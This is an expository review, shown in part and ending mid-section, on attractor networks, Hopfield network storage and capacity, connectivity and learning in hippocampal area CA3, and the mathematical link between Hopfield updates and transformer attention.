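# Attractor networks, hippocampal and cortical memory, and transformer attention

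## What are attractors, hippocampal memory and attention?

An attractor network is a network of neurons, real or simulated, whose connections push its activity towards certain stable patterns. Since the 1970s, such networks have been a leading account of how the brain completes a memory from a fragment and keeps track of position. This account focuses on the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form lasting memories of events, but also covers the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In machine learning, attention is an operation inside the transformer, the kind of artificial neural network behind current language models. It compares one list of numbers with many others and returns a blend of stored content, weighted by how well each item matches. In 2020, machine-learning researchers proved that one modern attractor network updates its state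 by the formula that transformers use for attention.

Theorists built attractor models of memory to explain how the brain recalls the rest of an experience from a cue that contains a small part of it. McNaughton and Morris (1987), in *Hippocampal synaptic enhancement and information storage within a distributed memory system*, give the example of a person who enters a familiar room in near darkness and still finds things using the few stimuli available. In *Holistic Recollection via Pattern Completion Involves Hippocampal Subfield CA3*, Grande, Berron and colleagues (2019) give the example of being asked whether you have been to a restaurant. You remember meeting a friend there, and then you also remember the piano or another guest's dog.

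### States, attractors and basins

In a recurrent network, the neurons' outputs feed back into the network as inputs, so its next activity depends on its current activity. The network's state is the activity of all its neurons at one moment. For a thousand neurons, the state is a list of a thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a thousand-dimensional space called the state space. This point moves as the neurons influence one another.

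Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow, so the network's activity returns to it after a small disturbance. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the network settles into it. Many model networks can be pictured as a landscape in which the state rolls downhill like a ball, each attractor is the floor of a valley, and its basin is the whole valley. A partial cue starts the ball somewhere on a slope. If the cue is good enough, the ball starts in the right valley and the network recovers the whole memory. A poor cue can start it in the wrong valley, and the network then recalls something else.

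A point attractor is an isolated stable state, the usual model of one stored memory. A continuous attractor is a connected line, ring or surface of stable states, the usual model of a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the direction an animal faces. If a disturbance pushes the network off a ring of headings, the network returns to the ring, but if it pushes the network along the ring, the network stays at the new heading. Both kinds of attractor depend on strong positive feedback, in which active neurons keep one another active, sustaining a pattern that would otherwise decay.

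"Memory" has two meanings here. Long-term memory is stored in the connection strengths, which determine which states are attractors. When an input puts the network into one of these attractors, the activity that persists is a short-term memory of that input.

The mathematical definition of an attractor assumes a closed system without noise. No part of the brain meets that condition, so Khona and Fiete relax it. They treat a circuit as effectively self-contained while its inputs are steady and do not favour one candidate state over another, and they allow noise to move the activity as long as it stays near the attractor. Their signs of a real attractor are that activity is confined to a small part of the state space, returns there after a disturbance, and remains stable there for long periods without input to hold it in place.

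### The hippocampal circuit

Signals reach the hippocampus mainly through the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area that gathers input from much of the rest of the cortex. The classic route then crosses three sets of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Perforant path fibres run from layer II of the entorhinal cortex to the granule cells of the dentate gyrus. Granule cells send mossy fibres to the pyramidal cells of area CA3, and CA3 cells send fibres called Schaffer collaterals to area CA1. *Entorhinal cortex–hippocampal circuit connectivity in health and disease* describes how CA1 and the adjoining subiculum close the loop by projecting back to layer V of the entorhinal cortex, which passes the signal to the neocortex, the large, six-layered part of the cortex. Some entorhinal fibres skip the dentate gyrus and run straight to CA3 or CA1.

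CA3 cells connect extensively to one another, whereas CA1 cells do so only very weakly, according to the anatomical review *Hippocampal architecture viewed through the eyes of methodological development*. In the rat, each CA3 pyramidal cell receives about 46 inputs from mossy fibres, about 3,600 directly from the entorhinal cortex, and about 12,000 from other CA3 cells (Rolls 2013, *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus*). A rat has about 300,000 CA3 cells, and Rolls estimates that the chance of a direct connection between any two is roughly 2%, counting both sides of the brain. But because the recurrent fibres spread through most of the hippocampus, Rolls treats CA3 as one network, able to link a sight represented at one end of the cortex with a place represented at the other. The counts are based on estimates from David Amaral's laboratory. A later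 review, *Hippocampal Discoveries*, revises the recurrent number with newer data, so 12,000 is best taken as an order of magnitude.

Wiring of this sort permits attractors. It does not guarantee them, since the strengths of the synapses decide which states, if any, are stable.

### Marr's proposal

The idea that the hippocampus completes patterns goes back to a theory David Marr published in 1971. As Willshaw, Dayan and Morris (2015) explain in *Memory, modelling and Marr*, he regarded the hippocampus as a "simple memory", a temporary store that records the day's events as patterns of neural activity and recalls a whole pattern when part of it recurs. Overnight, the contents would move to the neocortex, which would sort them into categories. Marr estimated that events could enter the store no faster than one a second, so he set its capacity at 100,000, about the number of seconds in a day.

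Marr's mechanism had three layers of cells: an input layer, a middle or "codon" layer, and an output layer whose cells also connected to one another. Storage relied on Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. When a fragment of an old event arrived, some of the right output cells would fire along with some wrong ones. The connections among the output cells then fed this activity back to them, while inhibitory neurons adjusted the firing threshold to keep total activity constant. Over repeated rounds, right cells would join and wrong ones would drop out until the pattern was complete to within a few per cent. Marr called this the collateral effect. He intended the completed pattern to travel back to the input cells, but left that step for a later paper that he never published.

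Later writers often give Marr slightly too much credit for the CA3 theory. Marr's output layer combined the dentate gyrus, CA1, CA2 and CA3, and Rolls points out that Marr never identified CA3 as the network that completes patterns. McNaughton and Morris did so in 1987, citing the fibres that connect CA3 cells to one another, and Rolls and others developed the idea into a quantitative theory. In a simulation at one hundredth of full size, two layers did about as well as Marr's three. Researchers also no longer accept his idea that memories move overnight from one store to another. They now think the neocortex forms traces at the same time as the hippocampus, which then helps to stabilise them, over a long period on the standard view.

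The two operations that survived, pattern completion and pattern separation, seem necessary for any such memory. Pattern completion recovers a stored activity pattern from a partial or noisy cue. *Evidence for holistic episodic recollection via hippocampal pattern completion* (Horner, Bisby and colleagues, 2015) applies the term to recalling whole events, as when the place alone brings back the person and object from the same event. Pattern separation converts similar inputs into less similar activity patterns, so that two lunches in the same restaurant do not merge into one memory. Theorists usually assign completion to CA3 and separation to the dentate gyrus. Marr's hippocampal model had no separation step, though he had worked one out in detail for the cerebellum.

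The hippocampus also represents space, which Marr's theory did not anticipate. A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires when the animal is in one particular spot. A grid cell, found in the medial part of the entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The review *The Map's Design* describes evidence that this firing provides a metric for navigation. A cognitive map is an internal model of how places relate to one another, which lets an animal make inferences about routes it has never taken. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, give a simple test of one. An agent sees a cat, steps north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. The last step returns it to the cat, which it can predict only if it has some understanding of how space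 works.

### Two kinds of associative memory

McNaughton and Morris show how one set of connections can hold several memories, using an example small enough to check by hand. Six horizontal lines cross six vertical lines, and each line is either on (1) or off (0). Every crossing starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 if both its lines are ever on together, which is a simple form of Hebbian learning. The network stores three pairs of patterns, one of which pairs 001011 on the horizontal lines with 100110 on the vertical lines.

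Recalling the partner of 001011 means adding up the three rows that the cue switches on, which gives 3 2 2 3 3 2. Dividing by three, the number of active lines in the cue, and discarding remainders gives 100110, the right answer. If the cue is damaged so that only two of its three lines are on, as in 001001, the sum is 2 1 1 2 2 1, and dividing by two still gives 100110. But after a fourth pair is stored in the same grid, even the undamaged cue returns 110110, which has one wrong element.

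This grid is a heteroassociative memory, which takes one pattern and returns a different pattern linked to it. An autoassociative memory returns a whole stored pattern when given part of it. The same grid becomes autoassociative if it stores each pattern paired with itself. If it stores 101010 and the other two cue patterns this way, the single active line of 100000 retrieves 101010. Rolls explains why the difference matters for memory of events. If a brain links the sight of a food to its taste by heteroassociation, the sight will retrieve the taste, but the taste will not retrieve the sight. In an autoassociative memory, any part can retrieve the rest, which is closer to how people recall a dinner.

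The grid produces its output in a single pass. A recurrent autoassociative network feeds its output back in as the next cue and can improve it over several rounds. Attractors arise in networks of this kind. The best-known such network is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982.

### Attention in transformers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* for translating between languages. It handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns every token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original model. The network multiplies each vector by matrices learned in training to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a query with the keys and returns the values in proportion to how well their keys match. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value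 memory in the brain*, liken keys to the index of a book and values to its text, because an index entry helps a reader find the right page but contains none of what the page says.

Whittington and colleagues illustrate the operation with the sentence "the cat sat ? the mat", where the network has to fill the gap. Suppose each word's key encodes its part of speech and the query at the gap matches nouns and verbs. Then "cat", "sat" and "mat" get most of the weight, so their values dominate the result, which the network can use to predict "on".

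The formula for all positions at once is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q is a table with one query in each row, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The raised T turns the rows of K into columns, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors element by element and adds the results, and it is large when the vectors point the same way. The network divides each of these scores by the square root of d_k, the number of elements in a key. In the original model d_k is 64, so the network divides by 8. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V adds up the values in those proportions.

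Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. If the elements of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more elements tend to produce larger scores. Multiplying the scores above by 8 raises the first weight past 0.999. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when scores are this large, the softmax's gradient is close to zero, which leaves the network little to learn from.

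Attention differs from the classic attractor network in two ways. Its keys and values can differ, so it is in general heteroassociative; Gershman and colleagues note that forcing them to be the same yields an autoassociative memory. A transformer layer also applies the attention formula once and passes on the result, rather than repeating the step until the activity settles.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

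Writers often conflate three claims: that brain circuits have attractors, that attention has the form of a Hopfield update, and that the brain retrieves memories as transformers do. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026) moves directly from the mathematical equivalence between attention and the Hopfield update to associative memory as a "candidate substrate" for attention in both artificial and biological systems, though the equivalence by itself bears only on the artificial ones. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, calls the transformer "a close functional analog of the hippocampal formation" because both bind items together and predict sequences. These shared functions don't show whether the two work by the same steps.

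Whether brain circuits have attractors is a physiological question, to be settled by recording from neurons and perturbing them, and softmax has no bearing on it. Khona and Fiete consider it settled that they do. However, their strongest evidence is for low-dimensional continuous attractors, such as a ring that represents an animal's heading. Finding such a ring in one circuit does not show that CA3 stores the memory of a particular event as a point attractor.

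*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that attention has the form of a Hopfield update, a result that doesn't depend on any facts about the hippocampus. The match holds for a single update, with the parameter that controls the sharpness of the softmax set to 1/√d_k, and the paper adds learned matrices for queries, keys and values to reach the full transformer formula. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the simpler case without learned matrices, in which the update equals a transformer's attention layer with one set of queries, keys and values.

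The idea that the brain retrieves memories as transformers do is a hypothesis about biology, and the least secure of the three. Gershman and colleagues propose a version in which the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, stores keys while the neocortex stores values. A brain could work like this without any attractors, by matching and reading out in one pass, and a brain full of attractors could compute nothing like a softmax. Whittington and colleagues' modified transformer develops responses like those of grid cells when it learns to navigate, but they say their case doesn't rest on that resemblance. They claim a mathematical relationship between transformers and neuroscientists' models of the hippocampus, so how much it tells us about the brain depends on how good those models are.

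## How does a Hopfield network store and recall a memory?

Most of the parts of the Hopfield network existed before 1982. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as on/off threshold units in 1943, and by the early 1970s Shun'ichi Amari, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen had built associative memories from correlations between activity patterns. In 1974 William Little studied states that persist in a recurrent network of on/off neurons. As Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Hopfield's contribution was to unify these pieces. He defined an energy function, which assigns a number to each state of the network, and used the fact that no update can raise this number to prove that the network must settle.

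Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, also showed why the units need a threshold. A linear associative memory, whose output is proportional to its input, can link a stimulus S1 to an output O1 and S2 to O2. But a cue that mixes 60% of S1 with 40% of S2 produces the same mixture of O1 and O2, which is usually meaningless. With Hopfield's on/off units, the network instead returns O1 whole with high probability.

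### The 1982 model

The network has N units, and each unit's state s_i is either +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). Hopfield used 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the algebra simpler and, as he noted, doubles the number of patterns the network can hold at a given accuracy. The strength of the connection from unit j to unit i is J_ij. Connections are symmetric, so J_ij = J_ji, and no unit connects to itself.

To update, the network picks one unit at random and adds up its input from all the others:

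h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j

The unit becomes +1 if its input is positive and −1 if its input is negative. If the input is zero, the unit does not change. The network then updates another unit. Hopfield chose to update one unit at a time because he knew of no evidence that neurons share a global clock.

Storage takes a single formula, the outer-product rule. Write ξ_i^μ for the state of unit i in pattern number μ. Then

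J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

Storing a pattern adds 1/N to the connection between two units if they have the same state in that pattern, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. This rule is only loosely Hebbian, because it also strengthens the connection between two units that are silent together. Each connection's final strength is the sum of these changes over all the patterns, so no memory can be read from a single connection.

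The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j

The sum counts every pair of units twice, and the ½ corrects for that. A pair lowers the energy when its units are in the same state and their connection is positive, or when they are in opposite states and their connection is negative.

A network of five units that stores the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1) has connections of +0.2 or −0.2. Suppose the first unit is flipped, so that the network starts from (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1). The first unit's connections from the other four are +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and +0.2. Multiplying each by the state of the unit it comes from gives +0.2 four times, so the input is +0.8 and the first unit flips back to +1. The other four units have inputs of size 0.4 whose signs match their current states, so the network reaches the stored pattern in any update order.

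The repair lowers the energy. Five units make ten pairs. In the damaged state, the four pairs that include the first unit each contribute +0.2 and the other six each contribute −0.2, for a total of −0.4. After the repair, all ten pairs contribute −0.2 each, for a total of −2.0.

The mirror image of the pattern, (−1, −1, +1, +1, −1), also has an energy of −2.0, because reversing every unit leaves the product of each pair of units unchanged. A cue with four of its five units wrong differs from the mirror image in only one unit, so the network settles into the mirror image.

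### Why the energy never rises

When unit i flips alone, the only energy terms that change are those containing its state s_i, which have the forms −½ J_ij s_i s_j and −½ J_ji s_j s_i. If J_ij equals J_ji, these terms add up to −s_i h_i, where h_i is the same input that decides whether the unit flips. Reversing s_i therefore changes the energy by 2 s_i h_i. A unit flips only when s_i and h_i have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. In the example, the change is 2 × (−1) × 0.8 = −1.6, which takes the energy from −0.4 to −2.0. Because the energy falls with each flip, the network can never return to a state it has left, and because it has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop.

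The proof uses symmetry to combine the J_ij and J_ji terms. Without symmetry, the energy depends on the average of J_ij and J_ji, but a unit's input depends only on J_ij, so updating the unit to match its input can raise the energy.

Units also need to update one at a time, because updating them together can keep the network from settling. Suppose two units share a connection of −1 and both start at +1. If they update together, both flip to −1, then both flip back, and this repeats forever. If they take turns, the first flips to −1 and then neither changes again.

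The proof guarantees that the network will stop at a local minimum, a state whose energy no single flip can lower, but this state need not be the memory that the cue came from.

Hopfield also tried networks that break the symmetry rule. He gave 30 units random connections, with J_ij and J_ji chosen independently, and ran one such network from 50 starting states. Every run ended in one of two or three final behaviours. Usually this was a stable state, but occasionally the network alternated between two states or wandered in a small region around one state. He reasoned that random asymmetry adds a term to each energy change that is as likely to be positive as negative, so it acts like noise while the energy still tends to fall.

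### Signal, crosstalk and false memories

A network that stores one pattern has little to go wrong. With p patterns in the same connections, put the network exactly in pattern 1 and look at the input to one unit:

h_i ≈ ξ_i¹ + Σ ξ_i^μ m^μ, summed over the other patterns

The first term is the signal, which has size 1 and always the correct sign. The second is the crosstalk from the other stored patterns. It depends on the overlap m^μ between the current state and pattern μ, which is 1 if the two are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if every unit has the opposite sign.

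For random patterns, each overlap has a variance of only 1/N, but the p − 1 overlaps together give the crosstalk a variance of about p/N. Physicists call this ratio the load and write it as α. A unit takes the wrong value only if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. At a load of 0.1, that threshold is about 3.2 standard deviations, so roughly 8 units in 10,000 are wrong.

Hopfield's own figures are worse because his 0/1 units have twice the noise variance. For 10 patterns in 100 units, he calculated that each unit had a 0.9% chance of being wrong and that about 40% of memories would be free of errors. In his simulation, 60% were. With 5 patterns, almost every memory was stable. With 15, about half ended up with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. He therefore put the practical limit at about 0.15N patterns.

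The network also has stable states that are not stored memories. One example comes from taking three random patterns and setting each unit to whichever state it has in at least two of them. This mixture disagrees with pattern 1 only where patterns 2 and 3 both do, which is a quarter of the units, so its overlap with each of the three is ½. Apart from a constant, the energy of any state is −N/2 times the sum of its squared overlaps. The mixture can still be a local energy minimum, but its energy is −3N/8, higher than the −N/2 of a stored memory.

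Hopfield stored 5 patterns in a network of 30 units and ran it from random starting states. About 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5% stopped very near a stored pattern. When the network started from a stored pattern with up to 5 units changed, it reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With 12 units changed, it did so 20% of the time.

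Similar memories can also interfere with each other. In a network of 100 units, two random patterns differ in about 50 places. Hopfield stored seven random patterns and an eighth that resembled one of them. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 places, both were usually stable. At 20 places, they usually had separate stable states, but these were displaced from the stored patterns. At 10, the two often merged into a single stable state. This interference is the computational reason for putting pattern separation before an autoassociative memory.

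### The limit of 0.138N

The crosstalk estimate above checks only whether a memory survives the first update. If a few units flip, they send wrong input to all the others, and some of those flip too. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, worked out where this process ends. They borrowed the replica method from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact through a disordered mix of positive and negative couplings. For a very large network without noise, the answer comes down to three equations:

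m = erf( m / √(2αr) )

C = √( 2 / (παr) ) · exp( −m² / (2αr) )

r = 1 / (1 − C)²

Here m is the overlap between the memory and the state the network settles into. The error function, erf, is an integral of the bell curve and converts a signal-to-noise ratio into an overlap. C measures how strongly units respond to a small change in their input, and r is the factor by which this response increases the variance of the crosstalk, from α to αr.

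At a low load, very few units have inputs near zero, so C is tiny, r is close to 1 and recall is almost perfect. As the load grows, more units come close to flipping, C rises, and the extra errors add to the noise that caused them. Just below α = 0.138, r is about 1.5. Above that load, the equations have no solution in which the network settles near a single memory.

The collapse is abrupt. At the limit, the overlap is still 0.967, so only about 1.5% of units are wrong. At a slightly higher load, the retrieval state no longer exists. In *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), the same three physicists described simulations just past this point, where the final states kept some overlap with the memories but had too many errors to be useful.

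As Hopfield had warned, overloading the network makes all its memories irretrievable, not just the newest, unless it has some way to forget. He suggested a simple method, keeping the strength of each connection within a fixed range, such as −3 to +3, where storing one pattern changes a connection by 1 in either direction. The network then keeps recent memories and loses old ones. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units, none was stable, but he could still usually tell familiar states from new ones, because units flipped faster at first when the starting state was unfamiliar.

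Amit and colleagues found that the memories are the deepest valleys in the energy landscape only below a load of 0.051. Between 0.051 and the limit of 0.138, the deepest valleys are spin-glass states, which resemble no stored pattern in particular. Recall still works in this range because the barriers around each memory grow in proportion to N and keep the network from escaping. Crosstalk has one benefit at loads above 0.03, where it makes the symmetric three-pattern mixtures unstable.

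The capacity of 0.138 patterns per unit holds only under specific conditions, though people often quote it for associative memory in general. The patterns are random and independent, with half the units firing in each. Every unit connects to every other, and the outer-product rule sets the weights. The updates contain no noise, the number of units N is effectively infinite, and a recall with 1.5% errors counts as a success.

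Requiring perfect recall lowers the limit to N/(2 ln N), which for 10,000 units is about 540 patterns instead of 1,380. If each synapse can take only two values, the limit falls from 0.138N to 0.10N, according to *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021). Better learning rules raise the limit towards N, and an energy function with sharper valleys raises it much further, a change that eventually led to the attention formula.

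The replica calculation also relies on an assumption that fails at very low noise, as Amit and colleagues knew, but the error is negligible. Dehghani gives a capacity of 0.1379 patterns per neuron for the original equations and 0.1382 after correction.

### Graded neurons

On/off units were an easy target for critics. Real neurons respond in a graded way, and they take time to charge up. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, replaced the flip rule with a differential equation:

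C_i du_i/dt = Σ_j T_ij V_j − u_i/R_i + I_i

The variable u_i is the neuron's internal voltage, and V_i is its firing rate, which rises smoothly with u_i along an S-shaped curve. T_ij is the connection strength, C_i and R_i are the cell's electrical capacitance and resistance, and I_i is external input.

This network also has an energy function. It contains the old pairwise term, a term for the outside input, and a new term that makes extreme firing rates costly. As the network runs, its energy changes at the rate

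dE/dt = −Σ_i C_i (du_i/dV_i) (dV_i/dt)²

The capacitance is positive, the square cannot be negative, and du_i/dV_i is positive because firing rate always rises with voltage. So the energy never rises, and it stops falling when the firing rates stop changing. The proof again requires symmetric connections. Dehghani notes that Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg found related results for a wider class of competitive networks.

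The steepness of the S-shaped curve, its gain, links the 1984 model to the 1982 one. If the gain is very high, the graded neurons behave almost like switches, and their stable states are the same as those of the on/off network. Lowering the gain moves each stable state inward, towards moderate firing rates. The states then disappear one at a time, each merging with the ridge that separated it from its neighbour. At very low gain only one state is left, with all outputs at zero, and the network stores no memories.

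Hopfield also considered spikes, the brief pulses most neurons use to signal. Treating them as random pulses around an average rate adds noise to the equation, and he argued that a little noise would not greatly change the downhill motion.

### Sparse activity and missing connections

In the 1982 model, half the units fire in every pattern. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* cites an estimate that about 1% of neurons are active in the human medial temporal lobe. The outer-product rule fails badly on such sparse patterns because most units are silent in every pattern, which makes any two patterns similar, and the crosstalk no longer averages out to zero. Amit and colleagues showed in *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity* that the number of retrievable patterns is then smaller than 1 + 1/a², where a is the average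 of the ±1 states. If 5% of units fire, a is −0.9, and the network can hold two patterns. The remedy is to subtract the average activity from each pattern before multiplying, so that a connection grows only when two units are both more active or both less active than usual.

After this correction sparse activity becomes an advantage. Tsodyks and Feigelman showed in 1988, for on/off units, that capacity rises steeply as patterns become sparser. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, extended the result to neurons that stay silent below a threshold and fire in proportion to their input above it, a fair description of pyramidal cells over their normal range. If a is now the sparseness, which for on/off units is just the fraction that fire, the number of patterns per connection grows roughly in proportion to

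1 / (a ln(1/a))

Going from 10% of cells active to 1% therefore raises the limit on stored memories about fivefold. Sparse patterns share few active cells, so they interfere less. In Treves and Rolls's formulas, as the active fraction a falls, the signal grows as 1/a while the noise grows only as 1/√a. But each sparse pattern carries less information, so the total information the network can return hardly changes.

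Real networks also lack most of their possible connections. In *An Exactly Solvable Asymmetric Neural Network Model*, Derrida, Gardner and Zippelius (1987) studied the extreme case, in which each unit receives input from only a few others, picked at random. Whether unit j connects to unit i then has almost no bearing on whether i connects to j, so the network has no energy function, but it can still recall patterns. It can store up to 2/π, or about 0.64, patterns per incoming connection, compared with 0.138 in the fully connected network.

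It also fails differently, with the overlap falling gradually to zero as the load approaches the limit. Noise-free recall in this network obeys the first of the three equations above with r fixed at 1, because a unit's errors almost never feed back to it. They therefore do not increase the crosstalk and cause a sudden collapse.

In this network, two states that start near the same memory stay close together but never become identical, so the attractor is a small region around the memory rather than a single fixed state.

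Treves and Rolls compared fully connected, layered and very sparsely connected networks and found that the differences in capacity disappear when activity is sparse. Capacity depends on the number of modifiable connections onto each cell, not the number of cells. They estimated that a rat's CA3 network could hold about three patterns for each recurrent connection onto a cell. With 12,000 such connections per cell, this is around 36,000 memories, roughly a third of what Marr wanted his temporary store to hold in a day.

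This is an approximate upper limit. The three-per-connection figure is a mid-range reading from their curves, and the count of 12,000 is uncertain. They also warn that the basins become very small near the limit, so a cue must already contain nearly the whole memory.

### Sequences

A symmetric network comes to rest, but memories of events unfold in time. Hopfield tried adding a second set of connections that link each pattern to the next one:

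ΔJ_ij = A Σ_μ ξ_i^(μ+1) ξ_j^μ

When A was tuned carefully, the network stayed near one pattern for a while and then moved to the next. It did not produce sequences longer than four patterns, and it followed even those unreliably.

Sompolinsky and Kanter (1986), in *Temporal association in asymmetric neural networks*, produced longer sequences and repeating cycles by making the asymmetric connections slow. Fast symmetric connections can hold the current pattern steady while the slow ones, which still reflect earlier activity, build up input that favours the next pattern. David Kleinfeld proposed a similar scheme in the same year. A network that repeats a cycle cannot have an energy function like Hopfield's, because the energy would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value.

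### What real neurons violate

Chemical synapses run one way, so, as Hopfield noted, a neuron may send signals to another without receiving any in return. When he simulated networks with only one-way connections, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of √2 and errors became more common, but the networks still had stable states. He also replaced each connection strength with its sign, discarding its magnitude. The network could then hold 2/π as many memories at the same error rate. These modest losses suggest that recall does not depend on the details of the model.

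Brains also violate Hopfield's assumptions in more serious ways. Signals take time to travel, neurons tire when they fire for long, and new input keeps arriving during recall. Dehghani warns that any of these can produce cycles, drifting activity or chaos, which does not contradict Hopfield's proof because the proof assumes these conditions are absent. A neuron's branches may also perform their own nonlinear operations, in which case one number per cell is not enough to describe the state. The outer-product rule describes how to write patterns into a network, but not how a brain selects the patterns, keeps its connections from growing without limit or moves memories elsewhere.

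Neither the energy function nor the 0.138 capacity limit applies exactly to the brain. Models with graded, sparsely active neurons and partial, asymmetric connections can still recover a whole pattern through feedback. Symmetric connections are sufficient for attractors but not necessary. Besides checking that activity returns after a disturbance, Dehghani suggests estimating the shape of the basins and testing whether some energy-like quantity falls as the activity settles.

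## Does hippocampal area CA3 behave as an attractor network?

If the hippocampus stores memories as point attractors, it most likely does so in area CA3, where each pyramidal cell receives thousands of connections from other CA3 pyramidal cells. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how these recurrent synapses change during learning, but their estimates of the number of synapses differ by a factor of four or more. The evidence that CA3 activity settles into stored patterns is mostly indirect. Researchers infer what the recurrent connections do by damaging part of the circuit and testing memory, or by recording place cells while the surroundings change.

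### How many CA3 cells connect to one another

Physiologists measure connectivity in slices of living tissue by attaching glass electrodes to as many as eight pyramidal cells at once, making one cell fire, and looking for a small voltage change in the others. In 2016, Segundo Guzman and colleagues found a connection in about 0.9% of such tests in rat CA3. *Developmental emergence of sparse and structured synaptic connectivity in the hippocampal CA3* (Vargas-Barroso, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,736 tests in mice of three ages. The rate was 0.91% in the oldest mice, which were 45 to 50 days old.

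These figures are too low because slicing cuts axons. When Vargas-Barroso and colleagues counted only sending cells that still had at least half a millimetre of axon, the estimate for the oldest mice rose to 2.17%, close to the anatomical figure of about 2% that Rolls uses.

A Berlin group found a much higher connection rate in mouse slices. Sammons, Masserini and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-type specific connectivity between CA3 pyramidal neurons may underlie their sequential activation*, report 65 connections in 734 tests, or 8.9%. The group reported 8.8% in 2024, but this agreement adds little because 238 of the 348 cells in the 2025 study were also in the earlier one. Electron microscopy, which shows the synapses themselves, gives better support. Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs*, also describe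 the recurrent connection rate as high in a block of CA3 that the Berlin group imaged this way.

Age explains little of the gap. The corrected connection rate falls as mice grow up, from 6.37% at one week to 2.8% at about three weeks and 2.17% at about seven. At 40 days, the average age of the Berlin mice, this trend gives a rate between 2% and 3%. The mix of cell types doesn't explain the gap either. About a third of the Berlin cells were athorny, meaning they lack the large spines on which mossy fibres from the dentate gyrus end. Athorny cells connect to one another at a rate of 15%, but the rate among the ordinary thorny cells is still 8%.

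Distance between the recorded cells should not matter much either, since Vargas-Barroso and colleagues found a fairly constant connection rate across distances in older mice. The remaining possible explanations are the angle of the slices and how much axon survives in them. The low figures all come from Peter Jonas's laboratory in Austria, where Jake Watson and colleagues also studied human CA3 and found sparse connections with unusually reliable synapses.

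The connection rate affects whether CA3 can recall a whole memory from part of it. Suppose a memory is a group of 1,000 active CA3 cells with random connections. Each cell then receives about 9 connections from the rest of the group at a rate of 0.9%, 22 at 2.2%, and 89 at 8.9%. In the Berlin recordings, a typical connection raised the receiving cell's voltage by 0.6 to 1.1 millivolts, and a resting cell needs a rise of roughly 15 millivolts to fire. At the lowest rate, the group could not reactivate a missing member through recurrent input unless learning had greatly strengthened its synapses or other inputs had already brought that cell close to firing.

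Rolls argues that sparse wiring also has an advantage, because it leaves fewer cell pairs joined by more than one synapse, and such pairs would distort the basins of attraction. The wiring also becomes less random with age. Small arrangements such as two cells that excite each other were more common than chance only in the oldest mice (p = 0.03). Storing memories could cause this, but so could a growth programme unrelated to experience.

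Cells with little mossy fibre input pose a separate problem for the theory. In the usual account, the strong mossy fibres impose a new pattern on CA3 during learning, and the recurrent synapses then store it. Zheng and colleagues traced about 25,000 mossy fibres onto 636 pyramidal cells in a mouse and found that 24% of the cells received few or none. Some other input, most likely from the entorhinal cortex, must determine whether these cells become part of a memory.

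### How the recurrent synapses learn

Hopfield's storage rule strengthens the connections between two units equally in both directions. Many synapses in the brain instead strengthen if the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weaken if it fires just after. Mishra, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetric spike timing-dependent plasticity at CA3–CA3 synapses optimizes storage and recall*, found that pairing the activity of two CA3 cells strengthened the synapse between them whichever fired first, over a broad window with a half-width of about 150 milliseconds. In their simulations, autoassociative networks stored and recalled patterns more reliably with this symmetric rule than with an order-dependent one.

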